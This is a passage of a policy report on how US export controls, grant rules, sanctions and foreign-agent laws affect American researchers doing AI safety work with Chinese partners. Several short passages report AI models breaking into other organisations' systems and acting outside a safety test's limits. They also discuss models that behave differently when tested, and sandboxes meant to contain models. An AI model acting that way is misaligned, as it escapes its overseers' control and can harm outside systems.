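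Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that this could become the first US–China mechanism specifically for AI crises. He thought named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help both sides establish the facts early. Earlier lines of communication have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

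On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next round of the dialogue was due that month, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. This is broader than the Biden–Xi agreement of November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no progress on the incident channel or on shared testing. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

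Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argues that talks are worth holding even if they produce no agreement, because they give Americans "visibility into where China is going". She was speaking at an event covered in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). But Chinese officials also learn about American work at the same meetings.

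Apart from the dispute over whether OSTP may take part, the incident channel faces a problem with company secrets, because private laboratories know the most about how their models fail. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority. An official might therefore need the developer's consent to tell Beijing exactly how an American model had escaped its controls.

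### Unofficial exchanges

Track 2 dialogues are organised policy talks between people who do not represent their governments. The best known on this subject are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. They bring together senior scientists such as Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the United States and Andrew Yao of China. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that AI developers should not cross, including building systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval. Later meetings took place in Venice and Shanghai.

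These dialogues mostly produce public statements. Joint papers are legally similar because they are also meant for publication, but they involve more private contact. Two teams writing a paper may exchange code, test results and drafts for a year before anyone else sees them.

Exchanges between companies carry more legal risk. A company might want to give a Chinese competitor the questions it uses to test whether a model will help someone make a weapon, or its method of training a model to refuse such requests. It might also give the competitor's staff access to an unreleased model. Such information is valuable partly because it is secret, so the exemptions for published research often don't apply.

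### Funding bans and disclosure forms

Funding restrictions generally apply only to the grant they are attached to, so the Wolf Amendment does not stop a private foundation from paying for a dialogue in Shanghai. But the National Science Foundation plans to limit the posts and funding that senior researchers it funds can accept from listed organisations, and those limits will still apply to the researchers who attend.

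Scientists with federal grants may also have to disclose their work with Chinese partners. The National Science Foundation's forms require researchers to list professional posts abroad, even unpaid ones, and significant free resources that take up their time, but generally not a trip to a conference that someone else paid for. An American who joins the advisory board of a Beijing safety institute, or whose Chinese partner provides free computing for a joint study, may therefore have to report it. Reporting it will usually be enough, but hiding it could lead to the kind of false-statement charge on which Charles Lieber was convicted.

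### When sharing information becomes an export

Export controls apply regardless of who funds an exchange. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main set, the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as goods. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' definition of *Release*, an American can release technology by letting a foreigner inspect something that reveals it, or by explaining it in conversation or writing.

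Under the legal definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, called a deemed export. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. According to the bureau's *Deemed Exports*, US permanent residents and people to whom the US has granted certain forms of protection are exempt.

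NASA's rule depends on where a person works, while export law depends on their nationality. A Chinese doctoral student at Stanford may join a NASA-funded project, but giving that student controlled source code counts as exporting it to China.

Most academic work on AI safety avoids these controls through two exemptions. The regulations do not cover published information, or information that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. BIS defines fundamental research as science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) treats a manuscript as published once someone sends it to co-authors, including foreign ones, with the intention of publishing it. This provision still applies.

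The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its staff that the research exemption does not apply if they have given a sponsor the power to approve publication or accepted limits on which nationalities may join the team. The exemption also does not cover existing controlled software brought into a project. If a company lends its private testing code to a university, for example, the code remains subject to the regulations even if the results are to be published.

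These conditions create a problem particular to safety research. A team that finds a way to make a model design a dangerous pathogen should probably not publish the method. But once the team decides to withhold it, the research exemption no longer protects that part of the work. A scientist who publishes everything can therefore face less export-control risk than one who withholds a dangerous result.

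A scientist who loses the exemption does not always need a licence. The regulations require licences mainly for items on a control list, for certain recipients and for certain uses. Ordinary AI testing code is usually not on the control list, so an American may generally send it to a civilian Chinese university. However, the list includes some technology for developing hacking tools and for making certain pathogens and chemical weapons, and these are among the tasks that safety researchers most want to test AI models on.

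The controls on hacking technology exempt reporting a software flaw so that someone can fix it, and sharing information needed to respond to a cyber incident. Either exemption could help a team whose model unexpectedly discovers a flaw. The exemptions would not clearly cover sending a Chinese partner a finished attack program for further tests.

### Listed partners and military uses

If the Chinese partner is on the Entity List, an American usually needs a licence to send it anything that the export regulations cover, including ordinary code that could go to Tsinghua without one. The Commerce Department often reviews these licence applications with a presumption of denial. The exemptions for published and fundamental research still apply.

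For example, an American could still attend a conference at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the listed institute that hosted the 2024 "red lines" meeting. They could also discuss published work and write an openly published paper with its staff. Emailing the staff an unpublished testing program would require a licence, unless the program came from research intended for publication. A university's lawyers may still advise against all of this, since it is hard to be sure that nobody will mention unpublished work in a long conversation.

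A separate provision restricts help from US persons, even when they export nothing the regulations cover. Citizens and permanent residents may not knowingly support Chinese military intelligence, or the development of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, without a licence. "Support" includes performing a service, so using only public information would not necessarily be a defence. The rule would not stop an American from explaining a safety test to a civilian professor, but it could apply to one who helped a military intelligence unit make its AI agents more reliable, even if they saw the work as preventing accidents.

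### Model weights and access to models

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control-list entry for the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, but the government never enforced it. The Trump administration announced the entry's repeal that May. BIS deleted it in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As of early December, the list has no category specifically for model weights.

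A company still cannot freely give its best model to a Chinese laboratory. The restrictions on listed recipients and military uses still apply, and Commerce can restrict a particular model by writing to its owner. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could access its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Commerce later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc 2026).

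The episode left open whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably isn't, because a release has to reveal the underlying technology, and a user who types a question and gets an answer never sees the weights or the source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

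Commerce could reply that access does reveal the technology, because a user who asks enough questions can train a rival model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes work back from object code to source code, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation arguably shouldn't turn model access into controlled technology. This is a good argument about the existing rules, but distillation is much more practical for a large AI company than the comparison suggests.

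Rozenshtein raises another theory that matters more to safety testers. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop certain controlled items, so a model's answer could itself be an export. Most answers would not qualify, but dangerous-capability tests try to obtain the kind that might, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. If an American tester obtained such an answer and forwarded it to Beijing, the model's public availability would not help the tester.

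In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Until Congress enacts such a law or Commerce sends another letter, a Chinese researcher's ordinary use of an American model is more likely to breach the developer's terms than export law.

Models with published weights are easier to use in joint research because an American and a Chinese team can each download the same model and run the same public test. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

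The November rule did add a restriction on computing power. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Most joint safety tests would use far fewer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the aim is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on rented American chips.

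### Sanctions and the exemption for information

The Treasury's sanctions can forbid nearly all dealings with a named person or organisation. The United States has no general sanctions on China, and most Chinese universities and AI companies are not subject to the strictest kind. Some companies are, including Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity firm that the Treasury sanctioned in January 2025 over its alleged role in hacking.

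Even when a company is under sanctions, the Berman Amendment bars the president from using the main sanctions law to restrict the exchange of "informational materials" such as publications. The Treasury has traditionally read this as covering work that already exists, not work made to order. An American could therefore send a sanctioned company a published paper on AI safety, but would need a licence to test the company's model and write it a private report.

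The exemption might also apply to AI models. In June 2026, Legion Legaltech sued over the order against Anthropic, arguing in part that Fable and its answers were informational materials. The argument is novel, and the Harvard Law Review notes that export controls rest on a different statute, which has no equivalent of the Berman Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says courts also have not settled whether model weights count as speech under the First Amendment.

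### Personal data

In April 2025 the Justice Department began restricting the transfer of Americans' sensitive personal data to China and several other countries. The rule sets a threshold for each kind of data, covering, for example, genetic data on more than 100 Americans and health data on more than 10,000. It applies even if people's names have been removed.

Most safety tests contain no sensitive personal data, because researchers write the questions themselves. The risk arises when an American company shares real conversations, perhaps to show how users manipulate a chatbot or become dependent on it. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, so a large collection of transcripts could exceed the limits.

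The rule mainly targets commercial transactions. Its ban on "data brokerage" covers selling or licensing data and similar deals, so it generally won't apply to co-authors who share data without payment. Two companies that swap user transcripts might be covered, since each gets something valuable in return. The rule also exempts transactions under a federal grant or contract. This is a rare case in which a National Science Foundation grant makes work with China legally easier, although the foundation's own restrictions would still apply.

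### Theft is different from exchange

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the clearest example of criminal transfer of AI technology to China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into a supercomputer. He pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, converted it to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. During this period he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. He also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai.

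Ding's case has almost nothing in common with a safety exchange, because he took information his employer wanted to keep secret and hid what he was doing. If Google gave a Chinese company its method for detecting dangerous model behaviour, that would not be theft, because an owner may share its own secrets. Google would still have to follow the export rules, which apply with or without the owner's consent.

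An employee who shares safety information without permission is in a more difficult position. Suppose an engineer at an American laboratory believes that a confidential testing method could prevent a disaster, and sends it to a professor at a Chinese state university. Ordinary trade-secret theft requires intent to benefit someone economically, which the engineer might not have. But economic espionage requires only that the person intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, and prosecutors could argue that a state university is such a body. They might decline to bring a case because the engineer had good motives, but those motives would not necessarily be a legal defence.

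### Foreign agents and private diplomacy

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 is one of two older laws that concern Track 2 dialogues in particular. It requires people to register with the Justice Department if they try to influence American policy at the request or direction of a foreign government or other foreign body. It exempts academic and scientific work, but the exemption does not cover political activity.

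An American who returns from Beijing and tells Senate staff what Chinese scientists think about AI risk is not acting for China. If a Chinese official had asked the same person to lobby the Senate for looser chip controls, the person might have to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. Cases between these two are harder to judge, since people at these meetings often urge one another to take a message home. The risk of prosecution fell in February 2025, when Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to reserve criminal charges under the act for conduct resembling traditional espionage. Civil enforcement is still possible, and a later attorney general could change the policy.

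The Logan Act of 1799 forbids Americans to correspond with a foreign government, without authority, to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. Read literally, it might cover an American who privately urges a Chinese minister to accept limits on military AI. But prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under the act, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions. Critics doubt that it is constitutional. Politicians invoke the act far more often than prosecutors do, so its main effect on a Track 2 dialogue is likely to be an occasional accusation in the press.

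### Senator Hawley's bill

In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a cheap and capable model, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would go much further. The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban imports and exports of AI technology between the two countries and forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with a broad range of Chinese organisations.

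Under the bill, a wilful violation of the trade bans would carry the criminal penalties in export law, up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Violating the research ban would carry fines of up to $1 million for an individual and $100 million for a company. A joint safety test with an organisation covered by the bill would probably be illegal, whoever paid for it, because testing a model is a form of AI research.

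Hawley's bill went to committee and has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though he could reintroduce it. The SIRA Act, by contrast, would not restrict privately funded work.

### A worked example

Suppose teams at an American university and Tsinghua write a test together to see whether AI models can find and exploit flaws in software. They use models with published weights, and a private American foundation pays for the American share. No one on the Tsinghua team works for a listed organisation or for the military, and both teams intend to publish all their code and results. The project would need no licence or certification.

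The table changes one fact at a time and leaves the rest as they were:

| Changed fact | Result for the American team |
|---|---|
| A NASA grant pays | Forbidden as bilateral work, unless NASA certifies it |
| A National Science Foundation grant pays | Allowed if Tsinghua is still not on a restricted list, with the disclosures the grant requires |
| The partner is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Allowed for published research, but other code and technology would need an export licence |
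| The American team also shares code that it will not publish | Usually allowed, but a licence is necessary if the code is on the control list, as some hacking tools are |
| A company lends the team an unreleased model | Allowed only with the company's consent, and subject to any order from Commerce |
| A Canadian university joins as an author | No change |

The Canadian author does not affect whether this project is lawful, because the foundation's money is not subject to a ban on bilateral work. If NASA were paying, a genuine Canadian contribution would generally make the project lawful, but it would not exempt a project with a listed partner from the National Science Foundation's planned ban.

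The export rules would still apply if the work moved to the United States. If a Chinese doctoral student from the Tsinghua team spent a term in California, showing controlled code to the student there would count as exporting it to China.

The legal position could also change halfway through the project. Suppose one of the models writes a working attack on a widely used program. The two teams agree to publish their method and the model's score, which remain exempt, but to keep the attack secret, which means it is not exempt. The Americans may report the flaw to the program's maker so that the company can fix it. Before sending the attack to their partners at Tsinghua, they would need to check whether it was on the control list, and they might need a licence for it even though it did not exist when the lawyers approved the project.

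## Would AI safety researchers be deterred, and what would reduce the risk?

Some researchers will avoid a project if its legal position can change halfway through. Nobody seems to have measured how many AI safety researchers have done so. The 2021 and 2022 surveys covered scientists in general, and the studies of joint papers cover the life sciences or many fields together. The closest evidence comes from AI research as a whole, where joint work with China seems to have held up better than in other fields, at least until 2021.

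### Joint work on AI

American and Chinese researchers wrote about 3% more AI papers together in 2021 than in 2020, according to Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). Their joint papers in all fields fell by 5% that year, according to a Japanese government count. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI publications and found that international collaboration peaked in 2017–21, followed by a split they call "strategic bifurcation".

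On those dates, AI collaboration peaked while the China Initiative was running and weakened after it ended. The prosecutions could still have contributed to the decline, because co-authorship reflects policy only indirectly and after a delay, as *The Securitization of Science* (2026) points out. But the US restrictions on advanced chips, which began in October 2022, and the commercial race to build chatbots fit the timing better.

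Recent conference papers show no collapse in US–China collaboration on AI. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* counted 141 papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions among the 5,290 at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the leading AI conference. In 2024 there were 134 out of 4,497, so the number rose slightly while the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), a study of 13 leading conferences, measured the share of co-author pairs who worked in different countries. This share fell sharply in one subfield, machine learning, to 5% in 2020–24. Work between the United States and China made up about 8% of international collaboration in machine learning, compared with 12.4% across the five subfields.

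The study suggests that worsening relations between the two countries caused the fall, but it did not test this. Part of the fall may come from how collaboration was measured. Research teams have grown, and a single foreign author is in two thirds of the author pairs in a team of three but only two fifths in a team of five. Politics also doesn't easily explain why collaboration fell so far in machine learning while computer vision researchers, who work under the same laws, wrote a growing share of their papers with colleagues abroad.

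The best figures on AI safety itself come from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. It kept that position through 2022, the last year with complete data, so the China Initiative did not push it out of first place. But most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author, and the ranking does not measure how many joint papers people decided not to write.

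### The NeurIPS rule of March 2026

Researchers can also lose contact with China because an institution misunderstands the law. In March 2026 the California foundation that runs NeurIPS published new submission rules. It said it could not provide services such as peer review to organisations under US sanctions, and linked to a government database of them. According to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, the database also included the Entity List and a list of companies with alleged ties to China's military. The rule would have shut out researchers at Tencent and Huawei, who regularly present at the conference.

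The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported that China's largest federation of scientists had announced a boycott. Tang's (2026) *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* reported that the federation accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". The Transmitter reported that researchers also complained on social media that the rule was unfair, and that some called for a boycott.

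NeurIPS soon apologised. On the website for *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), it admitted that the database covered far more restrictions than NeurIPS was legally required to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. The corrected rule, in *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only people and organisations under the strictest Treasury sanctions and those affiliated with them. Few Chinese universities or AI companies are in that group.

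The episode resembles the 2013 Kepler conference, when managers at NASA's Ames centre turned away Chinese postdocs whom the Wolf Amendment did not cover. In both cases the organisers reversed the decision after a public outcry. But the Ames managers had been under pressure from Congress, whereas the NeurIPS foundation blamed only its own mistake. Even the corrected page wrongly places the sanctions office in the State Department rather than the Treasury. Conference organisers are not usually experts on sanctions, so they will probably make such mistakes again.

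The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris. Its organising committee includes researchers from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

### What the dialogues reveal

Unofficial talks on AI safety have continued despite legal changes. In March 2024 the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, met in Beijing with help from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The academy's chairman and a former chairman took part, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. A year later the Commerce Department put the academy on the Entity List. Yet senior Chinese and foreign scientists signed another joint statement in Shanghai in 2025, aisafetychina reported in *Special Edition*.

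That is encouraging, but the best-known participants are people such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who work in Canada and have little to fear from an American grant agency. A Chinese postdoc in California on a temporary visa has much more to lose. An attendance list also leaves out everyone who turned down an invitation. Organisers could produce the first direct evidence of deterrence by recording how many Americans decline and asking them why.

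Organisers worry about what participants might give away. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published advice for them in *International AI safety dialogues*, mainly about Track 2 dialogues in which technical experts discuss catastrophic risks. Its companion brief, *Topics for track IIs*, covers what these experts can discuss without leaking sensitive information.

### How well does the comparison hold?

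AI safety researchers face several of the conditions that frightened other scientists, including vague limits. The National Science Foundation has not defined "collaboration", just as Congress never defined "bilateral", and lawyers still disagree about whether letting a foreigner use an AI model counts as an export.

The rules can also change after people have relied on them. Anyone who began a project with the Beijing Academy after the 2024 meeting would have had a listed partner within a year. In 2026, NASA began warning its grant holders about papers it had previously not checked. An AI safety researcher who follows the current guidance cannot know how officials will interpret it in three years.

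Many American computer scientists are of Chinese descent, and the surveys found much more fear among scientists of Chinese descent than among their colleagues. Scientists of Chinese descent are also most likely to have the language skills and personal contacts that an exchange with China needs. If they withdraw, organisers will find it hard to replace them.

There are three important differences, and they mostly reduce the risk of conviction:

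| How AI safety work differs | Risk of conviction | Risk of investigation | Risk of losing a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private money often pays for it | Lower, because there may be no federal form to get wrong | Little change | Lower for the project, but not for the researcher's other grants |
| Researchers often publish the results | Lower for export and trade-secret charges, but not for false statements | Little change | No change |
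| Both governments support talks | Slightly lower | Perhaps slightly lower | No change |

Private funding would reduce the risk most. Prosecutors charged Anming Hu and Feng Tao over what their universities told federal agencies, and a researcher who takes no federal money rarely has to make such statements. But many academics who work on AI safety also have federally funded projects, which still require disclosure forms.

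Publishing research reduces the legal risk of sharing it, since an American generally needs no licence to share what anyone can read. It would not have helped Hu or Tao, because prosecutors did not charge either of them with leaking a secret. Publishing also makes a partnership easier to find, as the House Select Committee's search for joint papers showed.

Open research also doesn't prevent investigators from making mistakes. Prosecutors charged Xiaoxing Xi, the Temple University physicist, because they confused one heating device with another. An investigator could just as easily think that a set of questions for testing a model's hacking skills is a hacking tool. Even if the error comes to light before trial, it may already have harmed the researcher. The Wire China noted that the cases against Hu and Gang Chen seriously damaged their careers even though neither man was convicted.

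Official support is the weakest protection, because the two governments have endorsed talks between themselves, not joint papers by professors. Even cooperation between the governments is still limited. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit in Washington ended without a formal agreement on AI. A defence lawyer could cite the talks as evidence that a client had an innocent reason for contacting Chinese scientists. But the US administration that endorsed the talks has also ordered audits of universities' Chinese partnerships, and defence lawyers report more investigations of researchers.

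Fear on either side can make an exchange fail, and American legal reforms would reassure only the American participants. Support from Beijing may do more for the Chinese participants. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in October 2026 that an official dialogue matters because it gives them a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

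### Can safety research strengthen a rival?

The security argument against these exchanges is that methods for making AI safer can also make it more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers and train the model to give answers that people prefer. This can teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes it more useful. Safety testers also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, so that they don't underestimate what it can do. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and that developers later built that instruction into some of their products.

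*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several countries, argues that some safety advances give nobody much of an advantage, like the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Boeing and Airbus compete for customers, while the United States and China might one day fight a war. A closer precedent is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them.

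Americans would also benefit if Chinese laboratories got better at containing their models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that in summer 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' systems, and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of a safety test. A Chinese model that escaped onto the internet could attack American computers as easily as Chinese ones.

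Bucknall's team tried to work out which topics rivals could share most safely. They looked for four dangers: that joint work would make AI more capable everywhere, that it would help the rival more, that it would reveal other national secrets, and that it would give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They then judged four areas of research:

| Area | Example | Main concern | Judgement |
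|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors might learn about a data centre's equipment and security | Less difficult |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A government might push standards that favour its own companies | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | A partner might use it to build more powerful AI or tamper with it | More difficult |
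| Evaluation | Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack | Testers might reveal secrets or ways to improve a model | More difficult |

The team considers verification relatively safe because it usually confirms a claim someone has already made and need not uncover anything new. Protocols also do well because they mostly record what both sides already know. The team does not rule out the other two areas. For instance, it considers tests for false or biased answers fairly safe, along with general testing software like that published by the British government.

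These are reasoned judgements rather than experimental results. Some of the team, including Siddiqui, work for the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in showing that cooperation can be safe. The paper also does not settle how much each kind of cooperation would achieve, so a topic could be safe partly because it matters little.

At the Brookings event where Chan spoke, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested technical exchanges on more ambitious topics: the risk of losing control of AI, models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build "sandboxes", closed environments that a model cannot escape. Most of this is evaluation, which Bucknall's team considers harder to share. But the team is less worried about testing the systems that monitor and control a model than about testing the model itself, so exchanges on sandboxes might be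 a reasonable compromise.

A topic that is safe for the country may still be legally risky for the researcher. Work on verification could involve designing secure chips, and an American might need an export licence to do that. A public test for biased answers falls in one of the more difficult areas but needs no licence.

### Ways to protect researchers

Adding a partner from a third country works well against a ban on bilateral work, such as NASA's, but not against the Entity List. Sending controlled code through Canada doesn't help either, because American export rules still apply when someone there passes it on. The extra partner must also make a real contribution, which takes time and money. Americans will usually find it easier than Chinese researchers to suggest a partner. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) found that in 2017–21 the United States had significant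 AI collaborations with 46 countries and China with only 17.

Meeting in a third country is a simpler version of the same idea. The 2024 dialogue in Venice and the Singapore meeting are precedents. Participants don't need an American or Chinese visa to attend, and Americans don't have to take their devices into China. But American law still applies to what Americans say at the meeting.

Researchers can reduce the risk by putting their code and results online before discussing them with Chinese colleagues, which leaves little to leak. Chan suggested that governments begin in a similar way, by discussing AI incidents that are already public. Publishing first has almost no drawbacks for ordinary research, except that the Chinese partners can't help design it. It is the wrong approach to dangerous findings, which a team should keep private.

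For unpublished material, a researcher can ask the government for advice in writing. The Commerce Department answers questions about whether its export rules cover a planned transfer, and the Justice Department gives opinions on whether someone must register as a foreign agent. An answer can take weeks, covers only the facts in the request, and doesn't bind other agencies.

Hu's case shows why the advice should be in writing and come from the agency that enforces the rule. Federal agents had told his university to go ahead with one of his NASA agreements, but prosecutors still based a fraud charge on that agreement. The university's written statements about NASA's ban helped acquit him, even though NASA read the ban differently. Written advice can therefore protect someone who relies on it honestly, even if it turns out to be wrong.

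A licence gives stronger protection than advice because it permits the transfer. The satellite makers Hughes and Loral got into trouble for helping China without a licence. Licences suit a company that wants to give a Chinese laboratory a private testing method, but not a research conversation, because nobody can list in advance everything that might come up. If the partner is on the Entity List, Commerce will often refuse the licence.

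Full disclosure is the best defence against the charges that academics actually faced. A researcher who reports every Chinese post, grant and gift of computing time is very hard to convict of hiding them. But in the National Institutes of Health investigations, more than half of the scientists in self-disclosed cases still lost their jobs. Many of those disclosures probably came late, after years of omissions, so the figure isn't good evidence that prompt disclosure is dangerous. Even so, the job losses suggest that a university should promise not to punish staff for declaring a lawful partnership.

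Congress could go further and create a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet set conditions. The export exemption for reporting software flaws is a small precedent. A safe harbour for AI safety might cover published tests, shared definitions of incidents and methods for verifying computing use, if researchers notified an agency beforehand.

The hard part of writing a safe harbour would be defining "safety". If the definition included reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company could use the safe harbour to share a technique that improves its products. If the definition were too narrow, cautious universities might treat everything outside it as forbidden. A safe harbour also wouldn't stop investigations, because officials would still have to find out whether a project met the conditions. Congress is unlikely to pass one soon, since most of its recent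 bills on research with China would add restrictions.

### Would the science agreement provide cover?

The 1979 US–China agreement on scientific cooperation is still in force, but in its present form it offers AI safety researchers almost no protection. The two governments amended it on 13 December 2024 and extended it for five years from August 2024, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024).

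*US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reported that the amended agreement covers only basic research. The agreement excludes work on developing "critical and emerging technologies". These include AI and quantum computing, according to The Watch's *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that the agreement was limited to cooperation between governments on matters such as earthquake sensor data. Few officials would want to rely on the argument that testing whether an AI system obeys a shutdown command is not "developing" AI. The argument would not help a university or private institute, which the agreement does not cover.

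China IPR (2025), a blog by the lawyer Mark Cohen, criticises this last restriction. Cohen argues that private participants are often more vulnerable than officials when relations are bad, so leaving them out removes protection from the people who need it most. He also notes that American agencies must now clear technological cooperation within the government before it begins. That could protect the officials involved but cause more delay.

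Even a broader agreement would not shield anyone from prosecution. The first Trump administration signed an earlier revision in September 2018, and the Justice Department launched the China Initiative less than two months later. As Cohen points out, the agreement is not a treaty that overrides other laws. An American working under it would still have to follow export controls and fill in grant forms correctly.

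The governments could still add an annex on AI safety that names approved topics and lets universities and companies take part. It could sensibly start with the topics that Bucknall's team considers less risky. Agencies could then write matching rules, and a university lawyer would have something official to cite when approving a project.

Some office would have to run it, but in April 2025 the State Department was planning to close its office for science agreements, according to press reports that Cohen cites. He suggested replacing that office with a joint one that would include the State Department, the patent office and OSTP. The Wolf Amendment would cover OSTP's part in any bilateral work with China, so the new office might begin with the same constitutional argument John Holdren had with Congress in 2011.
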